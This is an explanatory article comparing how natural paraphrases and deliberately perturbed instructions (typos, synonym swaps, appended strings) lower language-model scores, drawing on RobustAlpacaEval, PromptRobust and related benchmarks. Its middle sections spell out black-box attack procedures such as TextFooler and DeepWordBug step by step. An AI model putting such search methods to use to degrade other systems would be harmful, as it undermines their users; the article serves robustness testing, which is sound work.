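# Bad natural paraphrases and deliberately perturbed instructions: do they expose the same weakness in language models?

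## What are the two kinds of bad prompt?

A large language model is a program that replies to text with text. The input text is called the prompt, and its wording affects the quality of the reply, often in ways the writer did not foresee. Researchers study two kinds of bad prompt. The first is a request in good English that the model answers badly, although it answers the same request well when it is worded differently. The second is a request that someone has deliberately altered, with spelling mistakes, swapped words or stray additions, and that the model answers worse as a result. It is unclear whether these failures come from one weakness or two, partly because papers on the subject use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

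### Prompt, instruction, input, score

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting and its terminology, defines a prompt as an input to a generative AI model that guides its output. For example, an email program might send a model the words "Decide from the subject line whether this email is spam", followed by a subject line. The quoted words are the instruction, which tells the model what to do, and the subject line is the input it works on. Tests usually keep the instruction in a template, a fixed text with an empty slot, and a program fills the slot with one input after another.

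Not every prompt has both a stated instruction and an input. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark (a standard set of tests) built from altered instructions, gives the example "Write a story about a fox", which is all instruction and no input. Other prompts only imply the instruction, as when an English word and its Spanish translation are followed by a second English word with no translation.

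The names for these parts vary from paper to paper. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that an influential 2020 paper used "prompt" only for the word the model was to translate, and called the rest the task description. Zhu and colleagues do roughly the reverse. They call the instruction the "prompt", the material the "sample", and the two joined together the "input". In the *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024), the input is what the prompt acts upon. A claim that models are sensitive to "changes in the input" can therefore refer to changes in the material alone, or to changes anywhere in the combined instruction and material.

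To find out whether a wording is bad, researchers have to grade the model's answers. This is easy for the spam task, where the score is the share of emails on which the model's verdict matches the correct one, often called the gold answer. Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so they need another method. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model as a judge. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better.

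A lower score after a change of wording counts against the model only if the task stayed the same, and the two papers judge this by different standards. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the gold answer unchanged and removes nothing the model needs to answer. Cao and colleagues are stricter, requiring rewordings to match the original in meaning and also read fluently. "Decide from the subject line whether this eamil is spam" passes the first standard but fails the second. "Decide whether this email is spam" reads well but drops the restriction to the subject line, which slightly changes the task.

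Added text needs separate treatment from rewording because it adds to a passage's meaning without changing the correct answer to the question. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) adds a sentence to the end of the passage that the model has to read, chosen so that it does not contradict the correct answer. The paper uses this method because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which makes reliable paraphrasing hard. Added text that is irrelevant to the task and leaves the correct answer unchanged is a distractor.

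### The change and the choice

Two distinctions run through all this work, and papers often fold them into one.

The first difference is what the change looks like. A reader would not stumble over a fluent rewording, but would notice a misspelling, a slightly wrong word or a string of random characters. Zhu and colleagues show a range of these visible changes in different versions of one instruction addressed to a mathematics teacher. One version has "instructorr" for "instructor", another has "prof" and asks for the "address" to a problem instead of the answer, and another has a meaningless ten-character code near the end.

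The other distinction is how the tester finds the variant. In sampling, the tester draws variants without looking at how the model does on them. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, checked and corrected them by hand, and ran the models on the finished set. They then picked out the lowest score for each request, which is a sampled worst case because the results could not influence which paraphrases were in the set. In a search, the tester tries a variant, sees what the model does, and uses that to decide what to try next. The lowest score found this way is a searched worst case.

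Either kind of change can be combined with either way of choosing. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations, using the spam instruction. The example wordings are invented and are not test results.

| | Sampled: the tester picks blind | Searched: the model's results steer the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent rewording** | A colleague rephrases the instruction once, and the tester uses whatever comes back: "Using only the subject line, say whether this email is spam." | A program scores the model on many rewordings, rephrases the most damaging one again, and repeats: "Judge by its subject line if this email belongs with the spam." |
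| **Visible error or addition** | A program swaps two neighbouring letters at a random spot: "Decide from the subject line whether this eamil is spam." | A program finds the word on which the model's answers depend most, then tries misspellings of it until the answers go wrong: "Decide from the subject line whether this email is sqam." |

The two cells in each row look much alike. A reader can't tell from "sqam" alone that a program searched for it, because a careless typist could produce it by accident. Searched and sampled variants differ only in the procedure that produced them, so if a paper prints its altered prompts without describing the method, readers can't know which kind it tested.

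*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018 for finding fluent paraphrases that change a model's prediction. It starts from a sentence that the model classifies correctly and generates paraphrases with beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising candidates at each step. It stops when the prediction changes, or when an automatic measure of similarity to the original falls below a threshold. Methods that use typos and word swaps usually start by ranking the words or characters to edit. One method covered in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) scores them by how strongly they affect the model's prediction.

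Zhu and colleagues write the goal of a search over instructions as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big[f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big]$$

Here *P* is the original instruction, δ is the edit, and *C* is the set of edits the test permits. The sum runs over the inputs *x* with their correct answers *y*, *f* is the model, and *L* is a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. The search looks for the one edit in *C* that does the most damage across the whole dataset. Sampling can use the same *C*, but it draws a fixed number of edits without using the model's results to choose them, and the tester takes the lowest score among them. Both results depend on how much change *C* permits, so a rule that permits one typo and a rule that permits ten will give different worst cases for the same model.

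A natural paraphrase is a fluent rewording that keeps the meaning and that nobody chose for its effect on the model, whether a person or a model wrote it. Only the upper left cell of the table fits this definition. A deliberate perturbation is an edit that someone makes to test or mislead a model, and it covers the whole bottom row. The upper right cell contains searched paraphrases, which fit neither definition because they read naturally but a procedure selected them for the harm they do.

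Suppose one study samples paraphrases at random and reports a small drop in performance, while another searches for harmful typos and reports a large one. Typos may be worse for the model than paraphrases, or the search may have found more harmful cases than random sampling would. The studies differ in both the type of change and how the prompts were chosen, so comparing their results can't show which difference caused the larger drop. A fair test would hold one of these fixed, for example by comparing random paraphrases with random typos.

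Some edits, mainly synonym swaps, don't fit neatly into either row. Synonym swaps fit better in the bottom row, with the typos, because a program that replaces words one at a time doesn't rephrase the whole sentence and often produces phrases like "the address to the following problem". But *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) treats them as an easier way to get some of the paraphrases of a text, and *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) replaces a tenth of the words with dictionary synonyms and describes this as a simulation of paraphrasing.

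### What "adversarial" means

In ordinary English an adversary is someone who wants you to fail. The literature on prompts uses the word much more loosely.

Zhu and colleagues use the term "adversarial prompts" both for typos, synonyms and alternative phrasings that ordinary users might produce and for edits that an attacker might craft, which they admit is "a slight abuse of terminology". They borrow their procedures from earlier work on attacking text classifiers, but they say their purpose is to simulate naturally occurring mistakes, not to attack anything. Their seven "attacks" work in different ways. Some search for which words to alter. Others append a stock phrase such as "and true is true", or translate instructions from six foreign languages into English. In those, the candidate prompts are written before the model is tested, and the results can at most be used to choose among them.

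Other papers use "adversarial" even more loosely, without requiring a search. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* uses "adversarial prompts" for text with special characters inserted at random. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) uses "adversarial examples" for questions that a language model has rewritten to contain realistic errors, and notes that not all of them make the model fail. The 2019 survey calls a paraphrase adversarial only if the model gets the original right and the paraphrase wrong. The label can therefore refer to someone's intention, the method, or the outcome, and a prompt may qualify in one sense but not another.

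Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues separate fluent paraphrases from intentional perturbations, such as deleted words and shuffled sentences. They set aside earlier work on such perturbations, including the PromptRobust study (under its earlier title, PromptBench). They reason that a flawed prompt should lower a model's score, whereas a fluent prompt with the same meaning should work just as well, so a drop there shows something wrong with the model. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) also separates its study of reworded instructions from this earlier work, which it describes as testing models against adversarial paraphrasing and, in PromptBench's case, erroneous instructions.

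The argument is strong for deleted words, because a deletion can remove information that no reader could recover. It seems weaker for a single pair of swapped letters. A person immediately reads "eamil" as "email" and does the task as before, so a model that does worse because of the typo has also failed where a careful reader would not. Romanou and colleagues take roughly this view and group typos and paraphrases together as "semantics-preserving perturbations". The catalogue of test edits in *perturber* (2026) likewise lists paraphrases with realistic typos. Both camps have the facts right, but they disagree about how well a model should handle slightly careless writing, and no experiment settles that.

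### One instruction, or every request

In all four cells, the tester must also choose whether to reword one instruction for a whole dataset or reword each request separately.

Task-level rewording changes the template but not the inputs. Mizrahi and colleagues had a model write many versions of the instruction for each task, removed the faulty ones by hand, and ran each remaining version on 100 randomly selected examples to get its average score. This method suits a company that runs one instruction on thousands of emails. Zhu and colleagues attack instructions rather than samples because one damaged instruction can spoil the answers to many undamaged inputs.

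Case-level rewording paraphrases each request on its own. Cao and colleagues use the example of a person who wants a week's exercise plan with a rest day and a limit of 160 characters for each day. The instruction and the details come in one piece, and the request doesn't belong to a dataset with a shared template. Cao and colleagues object to the task-level approach partly because real requests look like this one, and partly because the instruction that works best on average may not be the best for each case. Romanou and colleagues also work at the case level, since they paraphrase the benchmark questions one by one.

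The level changes what "worst" means, and a tiny example shows by how much. Take two wordings of the spam instruction and two emails. With wording A the model gets only the first email right, and with wording B only the second. At the task level each wording scores 50%, so the worst wording scores 50%. At the case level the tester takes the worse wording for each email separately, finds a wrong answer both times, and reports 0%. The model and its four answers are identical in the two calculations. In symbols, if *s(w, i)* is the score of wording *w* on case *i* and there are *n* cases, then

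$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_w s(w,i) \;\le\; \min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(w,i)$$

The case-level figure on the left can never be the higher one when both calculations use the same wordings and the same answers.

Typos raise the same issue, and they can occur in either part of the prompt. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) swaps letters and deletes words in the input, the source articles that the model has to process, while PromptRobust damages the instruction. Both test "prompt perturbations", but garbling an article may remove a fact that the answer needs, which can't happen if only the instruction is garbled.

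## How bad is the worst natural paraphrase?

A fluent rewording usually changes a model's score by a few points, but with the worst of ten rewordings, a model can lose most of its score. The most direct evidence comes from RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark for which Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each request. The models tested in that work are now old, and newer tests measure something slightly different.

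### RobustAlpacaEval

The requests come from TinyAlpacaEval, a condensed version of a common test of how well chatbots follow instructions. One example in the paper is a request for a story about a five-year-old boy who never stops asking questions and hates rules. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, using a prompt meant to make them varied, and people then corrected them.

The paraphrases differ a lot in wording. Cao and colleagues counted how many words a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one paraphrase into another, and divided by the average length of the two. The average across pairs was 0.72, or about seven edits for every ten words.

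These paraphrases stand in for natural ones, but GPT-4 wrote them and people checked them by hand; none were collected from users. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Real users vary more than ten paraphrases can, but GPT-4 was told to make its paraphrases diverse, and one of the examples in its prompt changes "I have this text" to "I possess this text", which few people would type.

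GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model. The win rate is the average of the winning probabilities it estimates, and 50 means that the two models are level. A judge that favours its own answers would lower the scores for every wording of a request, so this bias should affect the gaps between wordings less than the scores themselves.

Each model answered eleven wordings of every request, the original and the ten paraphrases. The last column below gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely a request's eleven scores spread around their average.

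| Model | Original | Average | Worst | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 16.32 | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 12.86 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 24.56 | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
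| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 19.07 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 15.61 |

The average score across paraphrases stays within about six points of the original score, and for two models it is higher than the original. The worst score is much lower. Llama-2-70b-chat drops from an original score of 32.23 to a worst score of 9.38, a performance drop rate (the share of the original score lost) of 71%. Across the seven models, the rate ranges from 69% to 83%.

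Even the smaller changes in the average can reverse the ranking of two models. Llama-2-7b-chat beats ChatGPT by eight points on the original wordings, but ChatGPT is very slightly ahead when averaged over all eleven wordings.

### What the worst score describes

The 9.38 is the average of the lowest score for each request. No single style of writing produces it, because the worst wording of one request is unrelated to the worst wording of the next. A user who picked wordings at random would expect an average score of 29.18. To get 9.38, they would have to pick the worst of the eleven wordings every time, and the chance of doing that for even three requests is 1 in 1,331.

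The worst score therefore poorly predicts a user's experience over a month. It is more useful for indicating how often a request has at least one fluent wording that fails badly. Someone who asks once and happens to use that wording gets the bad answer, whatever the average. The worst score also needs some discounting, because it keeps falling as paraphrases are added and the lowest of eleven imperfect grades will be low partly by chance.

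The paper's appendix gives an example from Llama-2-7b-chat. In the original prompt, the model is told, "On the basis of the subject of the email", to "determine whether the email should be treated as spam or not". The subject is "Dermatologists don't like her!" The model answers that the email is probably spam because the phrase looks sensationalised, and this answer scores 0.9922 out of 1. The paraphrase reads "Examine the email topic to ascertain if it should be categorized as spam", followed by the same subject line. The model now answers that the email is not spam, on the grounds that the message addresses a specific person and has no obvious grammatical errors, though it was given only the subject line. This answer scores 0.0005.

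The paraphrase is slightly ambiguous because "it" could refer to the topic, and the model does begin its bad answer by discussing whether "this email topic" is spam. But the ambiguity would hardly mislead a person, and it doesn't explain the invented details about the message.

The three Llama-2 models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests, and the overlap across all seven models was close to zero.

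Bad wordings were also hard to identify in advance for a given model. Cao and colleagues showed four of the models the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better answer. Llama-2-70b-chat chose correctly 59% of the time, and the other three about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers also trained a small program to predict the better of two wordings from Llama-2-7b-chat's internal activity, but it did little better than chance.

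### Did larger models do better?

Larger models scored higher on average, but their scores were also more spread out. Between the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training), the average rose from 19.52 to 29.18 and the standard deviation from 13.32 to 15.61. In the Gemma family, the average doubled and the standard deviation rose from 11.78 to 19.07. Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not make models more robust.

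I would be reluctant to lean on that conclusion,

 because the smaller models had so little room to fall. Gemma-1.1-2b-it averages 15.27, and no score can go below zero. If the standard deviation is divided by the average score, it shrinks in both families, from 0.68 to 0.53 between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models and from 0.77 to 0.61 for Gemma.

### Rewording one instruction for a whole task

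In the task-level tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the paraphrases, and a manual check removed about 10% of them in one benchmark and 16% in another. For 14 tasks from a third benchmark, BIG-bench Lite, the tests used 7 to 12 instructions per task that Sun and colleagues had written. Those instructions date from 2023, after the tested models had finished training, so the models can't have been trained on them.

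The human-written instructions also changed the results. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the models separately under each instruction and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 across the 14 tasks, and they classed it as weak on 5 of them. The differences between instructions were statistically significant on half of the tasks. For the machine-written paraphrases, the same test gave significant differences on 21 of 25 tasks, but each task had around 200 paraphrases, which makes a difference much easier to detect.

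These figures concern rankings. The paper's summary scores use the best and the average instruction, so the paper has no direct counterpart to the 9.38. It does show that a task-level average can hide many failures. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7b and Vicuna-13b both reached 74% accuracy with their best instruction but averaged only 17% and 15% over all instructions.

Very small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. On a task that asks for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL by an average of 46 percentage points. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, a smaller model from the same family, by 28 points. Most of the small edits that Mizrahi and colleagues compared changed accuracy far less.

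### Which kinds of rewording help or hurt?

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, sorted rewordings by type of linguistic change. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to make 26 types of change, such as swapping vocabulary or rearranging syntax, and applied each type to the instructions for 120 tasks. Five models, including two sizes of Llama 3, then attempted the tasks.

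The median gain from rewording was slightly larger than the median loss, at 1.16% against 0.87%. Vocabulary changes had the largest median gain, at 1.26%. The paper also highlights bigger gains, such as 6.7% for the model Mixtral 8x7B, but those count only the paraphrases that beat the original.

Some of the improvement probably comes from changes that did more than reword the instruction. In one of the paper's examples of a successful change, "Determine how people feel about this text" becomes an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral, which adds a list of the allowed answers.

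No type of change was safe for every model. Changes to word forms, including modal verbs such as "should" and "must", improved the summaries of Command R+, the largest model tested, by 23.6% but made those of Llama 3 8B 16.4% worse. In RobustAlpacaEval, the bad wordings also differed between models from different families. The small medians are consistent with these large changes because a median describes only the middle of the range. Similarly, RobustAlpacaEval's averages moved little while its worst scores fell sharply.

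### Newer models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. It covers 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that were too close to the original or had changed its meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The 13 models always chose their most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness from their answers.

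Faghih and colleagues recorded whether the model answered each question correctly on every wording and whether it did so on at least one. The share of questions it answered correctly on every wording is its worst-case accuracy over the sampled wordings, with the worst wording chosen separately for each question, as in RobustAlpacaEval. The table gives results in per cent for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods.

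| Model | Original | Average | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 20.4 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35.7 | 38.6 | 16.9 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |

Again, average scores are close to the original and the worst case is much lower. But GPT-4.1 loses only 23% of its original score in the worst case, far less than any model in RobustAlpacaEval. Better models may be part of the reason. The gap could also come entirely from differences between the tests, since this one grades short factual answers as right or wrong, while RobustAlpacaEval compares open-ended answers with those of a strong rival model. The paper's mathematics results are less useful here because its tables disagree. GPT-4.1 answers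 every wording correctly for 70.0% of the GSM8K questions in one table and 87.2% in another.

Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen 3 models gave more consistent answers, which seems to contradict Cao and colleagues. Differences in how high the models score could explain both results. A model that gets nearly everything wrong, or nearly everything right, has little room to vary. In the Qwen 3 family, the gap between the last two columns is 35 points for the smallest model, 46 for the 4B model and 31 for the 32B model. The models in RobustAlpacaEval all started near the bottom of the scale, so improvement moved them towards the middle, where scores can vary more.

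Two other recent tests report overall scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about how models use long-term memories, includes a check that paraphrases each of 50 samples once. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate on one kind of error rose from 68% to 76%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 36% to 34%, and GPT-5.2's rate on another kind stayed at 52%.

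Stable totals like these can hide changes in individual answers. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across all wordings of each question. The two results differed for 23% of the questions, but the score stayed the same because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost, and the other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

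None of these three newer tests repeats the design of RobustAlpacaEval, which uses open-ended requests and hand-corrected paraphrases and reports the worst win rate for each request. RobustAlpacaEval measured drop rates of 69% to 83% on models from 2023 and early 2024, and the newer tests don't show what the rates would be for current models.

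## What do deliberate typos and word swaps do?

Most tests of damaged instructions use programs that researchers first wrote to fool text classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "positive" and "negative". These programs are black-box attacks, meaning they search for harmful edits using only the model's answers and confidence scores, without access to the inside of the model.

### Word swaps

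Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces words one at a time, starting with those that matter most to the model's answer. To find them, it deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here *X* is the text, *X*∖*w* is the text without the word *w*, and *F*<sub>Y</sub> is the model's confidence in the correct label *Y*. If deleting *w* changes the model's answer, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the wrong label. The program skips very common words such as "the" and ranks the rest.

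It then takes up to 50 near-synonyms of the top-ranked word and discards any that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate model to estimate how close the new sentence is in meaning to the original, and discards candidates that score below a set threshold. If any remaining candidates change the target model's answer, the program chooses the one among them that stays closest to the original meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the target model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

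This method reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews by changing about 17% of the words. Each attack took 166 queries to the model on average. The program altered the reviews, but an attack on an instruction has to work slightly differently. One instruction serves many inputs, so the program has to look at the model's results on the whole dataset instead of trying to change a single answer.

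Suppose a model sorts 100 emails with the instruction "Decide from the subject line whether this email is spam" and gets 90 right. The scores in this example are invented.

1. The program deletes each word in turn and runs the emails again. Without "spam" the model gets 52 right, without "subject" 74, and without any other word at least 80. "Spam" therefore comes first and "subject" second.
2. For "spam", the program finds "junk", "trash", "meat" and "unsolicited". The part-of-speech check removes "unsolicited", and the similarity check removes "meat".
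3. The model gets 88 emails right with "junk" and 79 with "trash", so the program keeps "trash".
4. For "subject", the candidates are "topic" and "theme". With "trash" already in place, the model gets 75 right with "topic" and 63 with "theme", so the program keeps "theme".
5. No other swap passes the checks and lowers the score further, so the program stops at "Decide from the theme line whether this email is trash".

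The program never goes back to try "junk" with "theme", which might have been even worse. This kind of search finds a bad case within the allowed set, but it can miss the worst one.

### Typos

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which also begins by ranking the words. One of its ranking methods replaces each word with a marker for "unknown word" and measures how much the model's output changes. The program then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two letters, or by substituting, deleting or inserting one, so "spam" could become "sapm", "spom", "spm" or "spaum".

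The method suited the models of the time, many of which had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same unknown word, so one wrong letter could erase a word. Gao and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 68% on average for a model that read whole words and by 48% for one that read individual letters, so the missing dictionary entry can't be the only reason typos do harm. Current language models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, which preserves some of the spelling.

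TextBugger, another typo program, can also repeat a letter.

### PromptRobust

In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues turned these programs on instructions, looking for the permitted edit that does the most damage across a whole dataset. They report the damage as a performance drop rate:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{total score with the altered instruction}}{\text{total score with the original instruction}}$$

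In the spam example, the drop rate is 1 − 63/90 = 0.30. A negative rate means the altered instruction worked better. The rate depends heavily on the starting score. A model that falls from 90 to 63 and one that falls from 30 to 3 both lose 27 points, but the second has a drop rate of 0.90.

The benchmark covers 13 datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment, checking grammar, translating and solving mathematical problems. Zhu and colleagues used four types of prompt, which either stated the task directly or gave the model a role, such as a mathematics instructor, with or without three solved examples. For each dataset, they attacked three prompts of each type with seven methods, separately for five models. That would make 5,460 altered prompts, but the total is 4,788 because they left out two models on four datasets where those models gave meaningless output.

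Finding one altered prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, so the tests used a sample of at most 1,000 items from each dataset, and only 200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on some of the larger datasets.

The table gives each method's average drop rate, overall and by model. TextFooler and BertAttack swap words. CheckList adds a random string of characters, StressTest adds a stock phrase, and the last method uses instructions translated into English.

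| Method | Overall | UL2 | T5-large | ChatGPT | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| TextFooler | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| BertAttack | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| CheckList | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
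| StressTest | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Translation | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Word swaps lowered scores the most overall, by up to 33%. (The paper's introduction gives 39%, which doesn't match its table or results section.) Typos lowered scores by about a fifth. The translated instructions lowered them about as much as typos did, although many contain no visible error. One turns the long instruction to a mathematics instructor into "Compute the result of", followed by the problem.

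The overall figures are rough. They are lower than a plain average across the 13 datasets, which would give 0.26 for TextBugger, but the methods rank in the same order. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages or larger. BertAttack's is 0.34, so some prompts worked almost as well as before while others became nearly useless.

The size of the drop also varied by task. BertAttack's average drop was 0.52 on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, but only 0.10 on translating United Nations documents. Scoring may explain some of this gap, because an imperfect translation can get partial credit, while a wrong label, or any reply that isn't a permitted label, gets none. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a misspelled instruction led a model to answer "None of the above choices" when it had to choose between positive and negative.

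The average drop was smaller for prompts with three solved examples (0.21) than for prompts without any (0.33 to 0.34). A model can work out the task from the examples even if the instruction is damaged.

The programs were allowed to change the prompts heavily. DeepWordBug could make up to 30 single-letter edits, although the instruction to the mathematics instructor is only about 85 characters long. For TextFooler, Zhu and colleagues lowered the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.6, from the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues had used. In a small human check, five volunteers found at least 85% of the altered prompts acceptable, but 30 edits is still a very high limit for imitating typing mistakes.

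### Why did the models differ so much?

Averaged over all the methods, models lost between 8% of their score (UL2 and GPT-4) and 69% (Vicuna). Model size doesn't explain these differences. T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters, lost 13%, while Llama 2, with 13 billion, lost 51%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of fine-tuning (further training after the main training) matters, and that some models may have memorised parts of the test data.

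Vicuna's figure needs particular care because the model often failed even with undamaged instructions. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it averaged 21% across the original prompts, while random guessing would score about 50%. It probably often gave no usable label. Llama 2 scored 15% on another two-way choice. When scores are this low and unstable, a small change in the form of the answers can produce a huge drop rate.

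Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the prompts that the programs had made against ChatGPT, because running the search on GPT-4 itself would have cost too much. GPT-4's low rate of 0.08 therefore doesn't come from a search for its worst case, and a search that used the model's own answers might have found much more damaging prompts.

That concern is serious because the altered prompts transferred poorly between models. Zhu and colleagues took the most damaging prompts found for one model and tried them on another. The table shows how much ChatGPT's score dropped when the programs searched against ChatGPT itself and when they searched against T5-large.

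| Method | Search against ChatGPT | Search against T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| TextFooler | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| BertAttack | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Typos lost nearly all their effect on ChatGPT, while word swaps kept a third to a half of theirs. One possible reason is that some swaps change what the instruction says. An instruction to calculate the "address" to a problem would confuse any model, whereas a harmful typo may depend on how one model handles a particular string of letters. GPT-4 shows the same pattern with the prompts made for ChatGPT. Typos reduce its performance very little, while word swaps reduce it by 18% to 27%.

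Some transferred prompts improved scores. The BertAttack prompts created to attack UL2 raised Vicuna's score by 70% on average, but the effect varied enormously, and percentage changes are unreliable here because Vicuna's starting scores were low.

GPT-4 did much worse when the test inputs were altered as well as the instructions. Zhu and colleagues combined the altered instructions with AdvGLUE, a collection of test inputs that other researchers had altered to mislead models. GPT-4's accuracy on these inputs was 67% with normal instructions, 64% with DeepWordBug's typos in the instructions, and 11% with TextFooler's word swaps. On the film-review task, it scored exactly 0% with BertAttack's instructions. A model that was merely confused about the reviews should still get some right by luck, so the altered instruction probably changed the task or the form of the answer.

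### Starting from the best prompts

Regression to the mean may explain another part of the measured drop. For each type of prompt, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten versions, tested them, and attacked only the three that scored highest. An instruction that scores highest out of ten does so partly because it is good and partly because it happens to suit that model and that set of questions. Almost any change, not just a typo or synonym, can remove that lucky advantage and move the score back towards that of a typical instruction.

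A rough calculation suggests how large this effect could be. If scores follow a bell curve, the best three of ten prompts average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. On the film reviews, ChatGPT's original prompts averaged 92.9% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the best three would average about 96.4%. An edit that only removed their advantage would produce a drop rate of 0.04. The measured average for ChatGPT on that dataset was 0.17, so most of the drop must come from something else.

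The effect could be much larger for less stable models and harder tasks. The same calculation gives 0.44 for Vicuna on the film reviews, about half the measured 0.83. ChatGPT averaged 13.1% on the mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so the calculation gives 0.41, more than the measured 0.33. These estimates are probably too high, because some of the spread comes from differences between the four types of prompt, and the selection took place within each type. A small edit is also unlikely to remove all of a good prompt's advantage.

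A fair control would apply random edits to the same three prompts and subtract the resulting performance drop from the drop caused by the attack. Gao and colleagues included a random baseline when they tested classifiers and reported that DeepWordBug did more damage. For instructions, the PromptRobust averages combine the harm due to the search with the harm that any edit to a top-ranked prompt would do.

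*Robustness of Prompting* gives some idea of what typos do without a search. A language model added errors to arithmetic questions without checking which ones caused wrong answers. With scrambled or wrong letters, average accuracy over six sets of questions fell from 84.3% to 77.5%, a drop rate of 0.08. The drop rate was 0.10 when letters were replaced with lookalike symbols and 0.14 when words were replaced with others that sound the same, such as "bee" for "be". These drops are smaller than most in PromptRobust's overall column. The search is only one possible explanation for the gap, because the errors here were in the questions and the tasks were different.

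### Which part of a prompt is most fragile?

PromptRobust, from 2023, used mostly short prompts. Prompts in real products are often much longer and include a role for the model, background information and rules for the answer's format. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, published in 2026, tests whether damage to some of these parts matters more than damage to others, using five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

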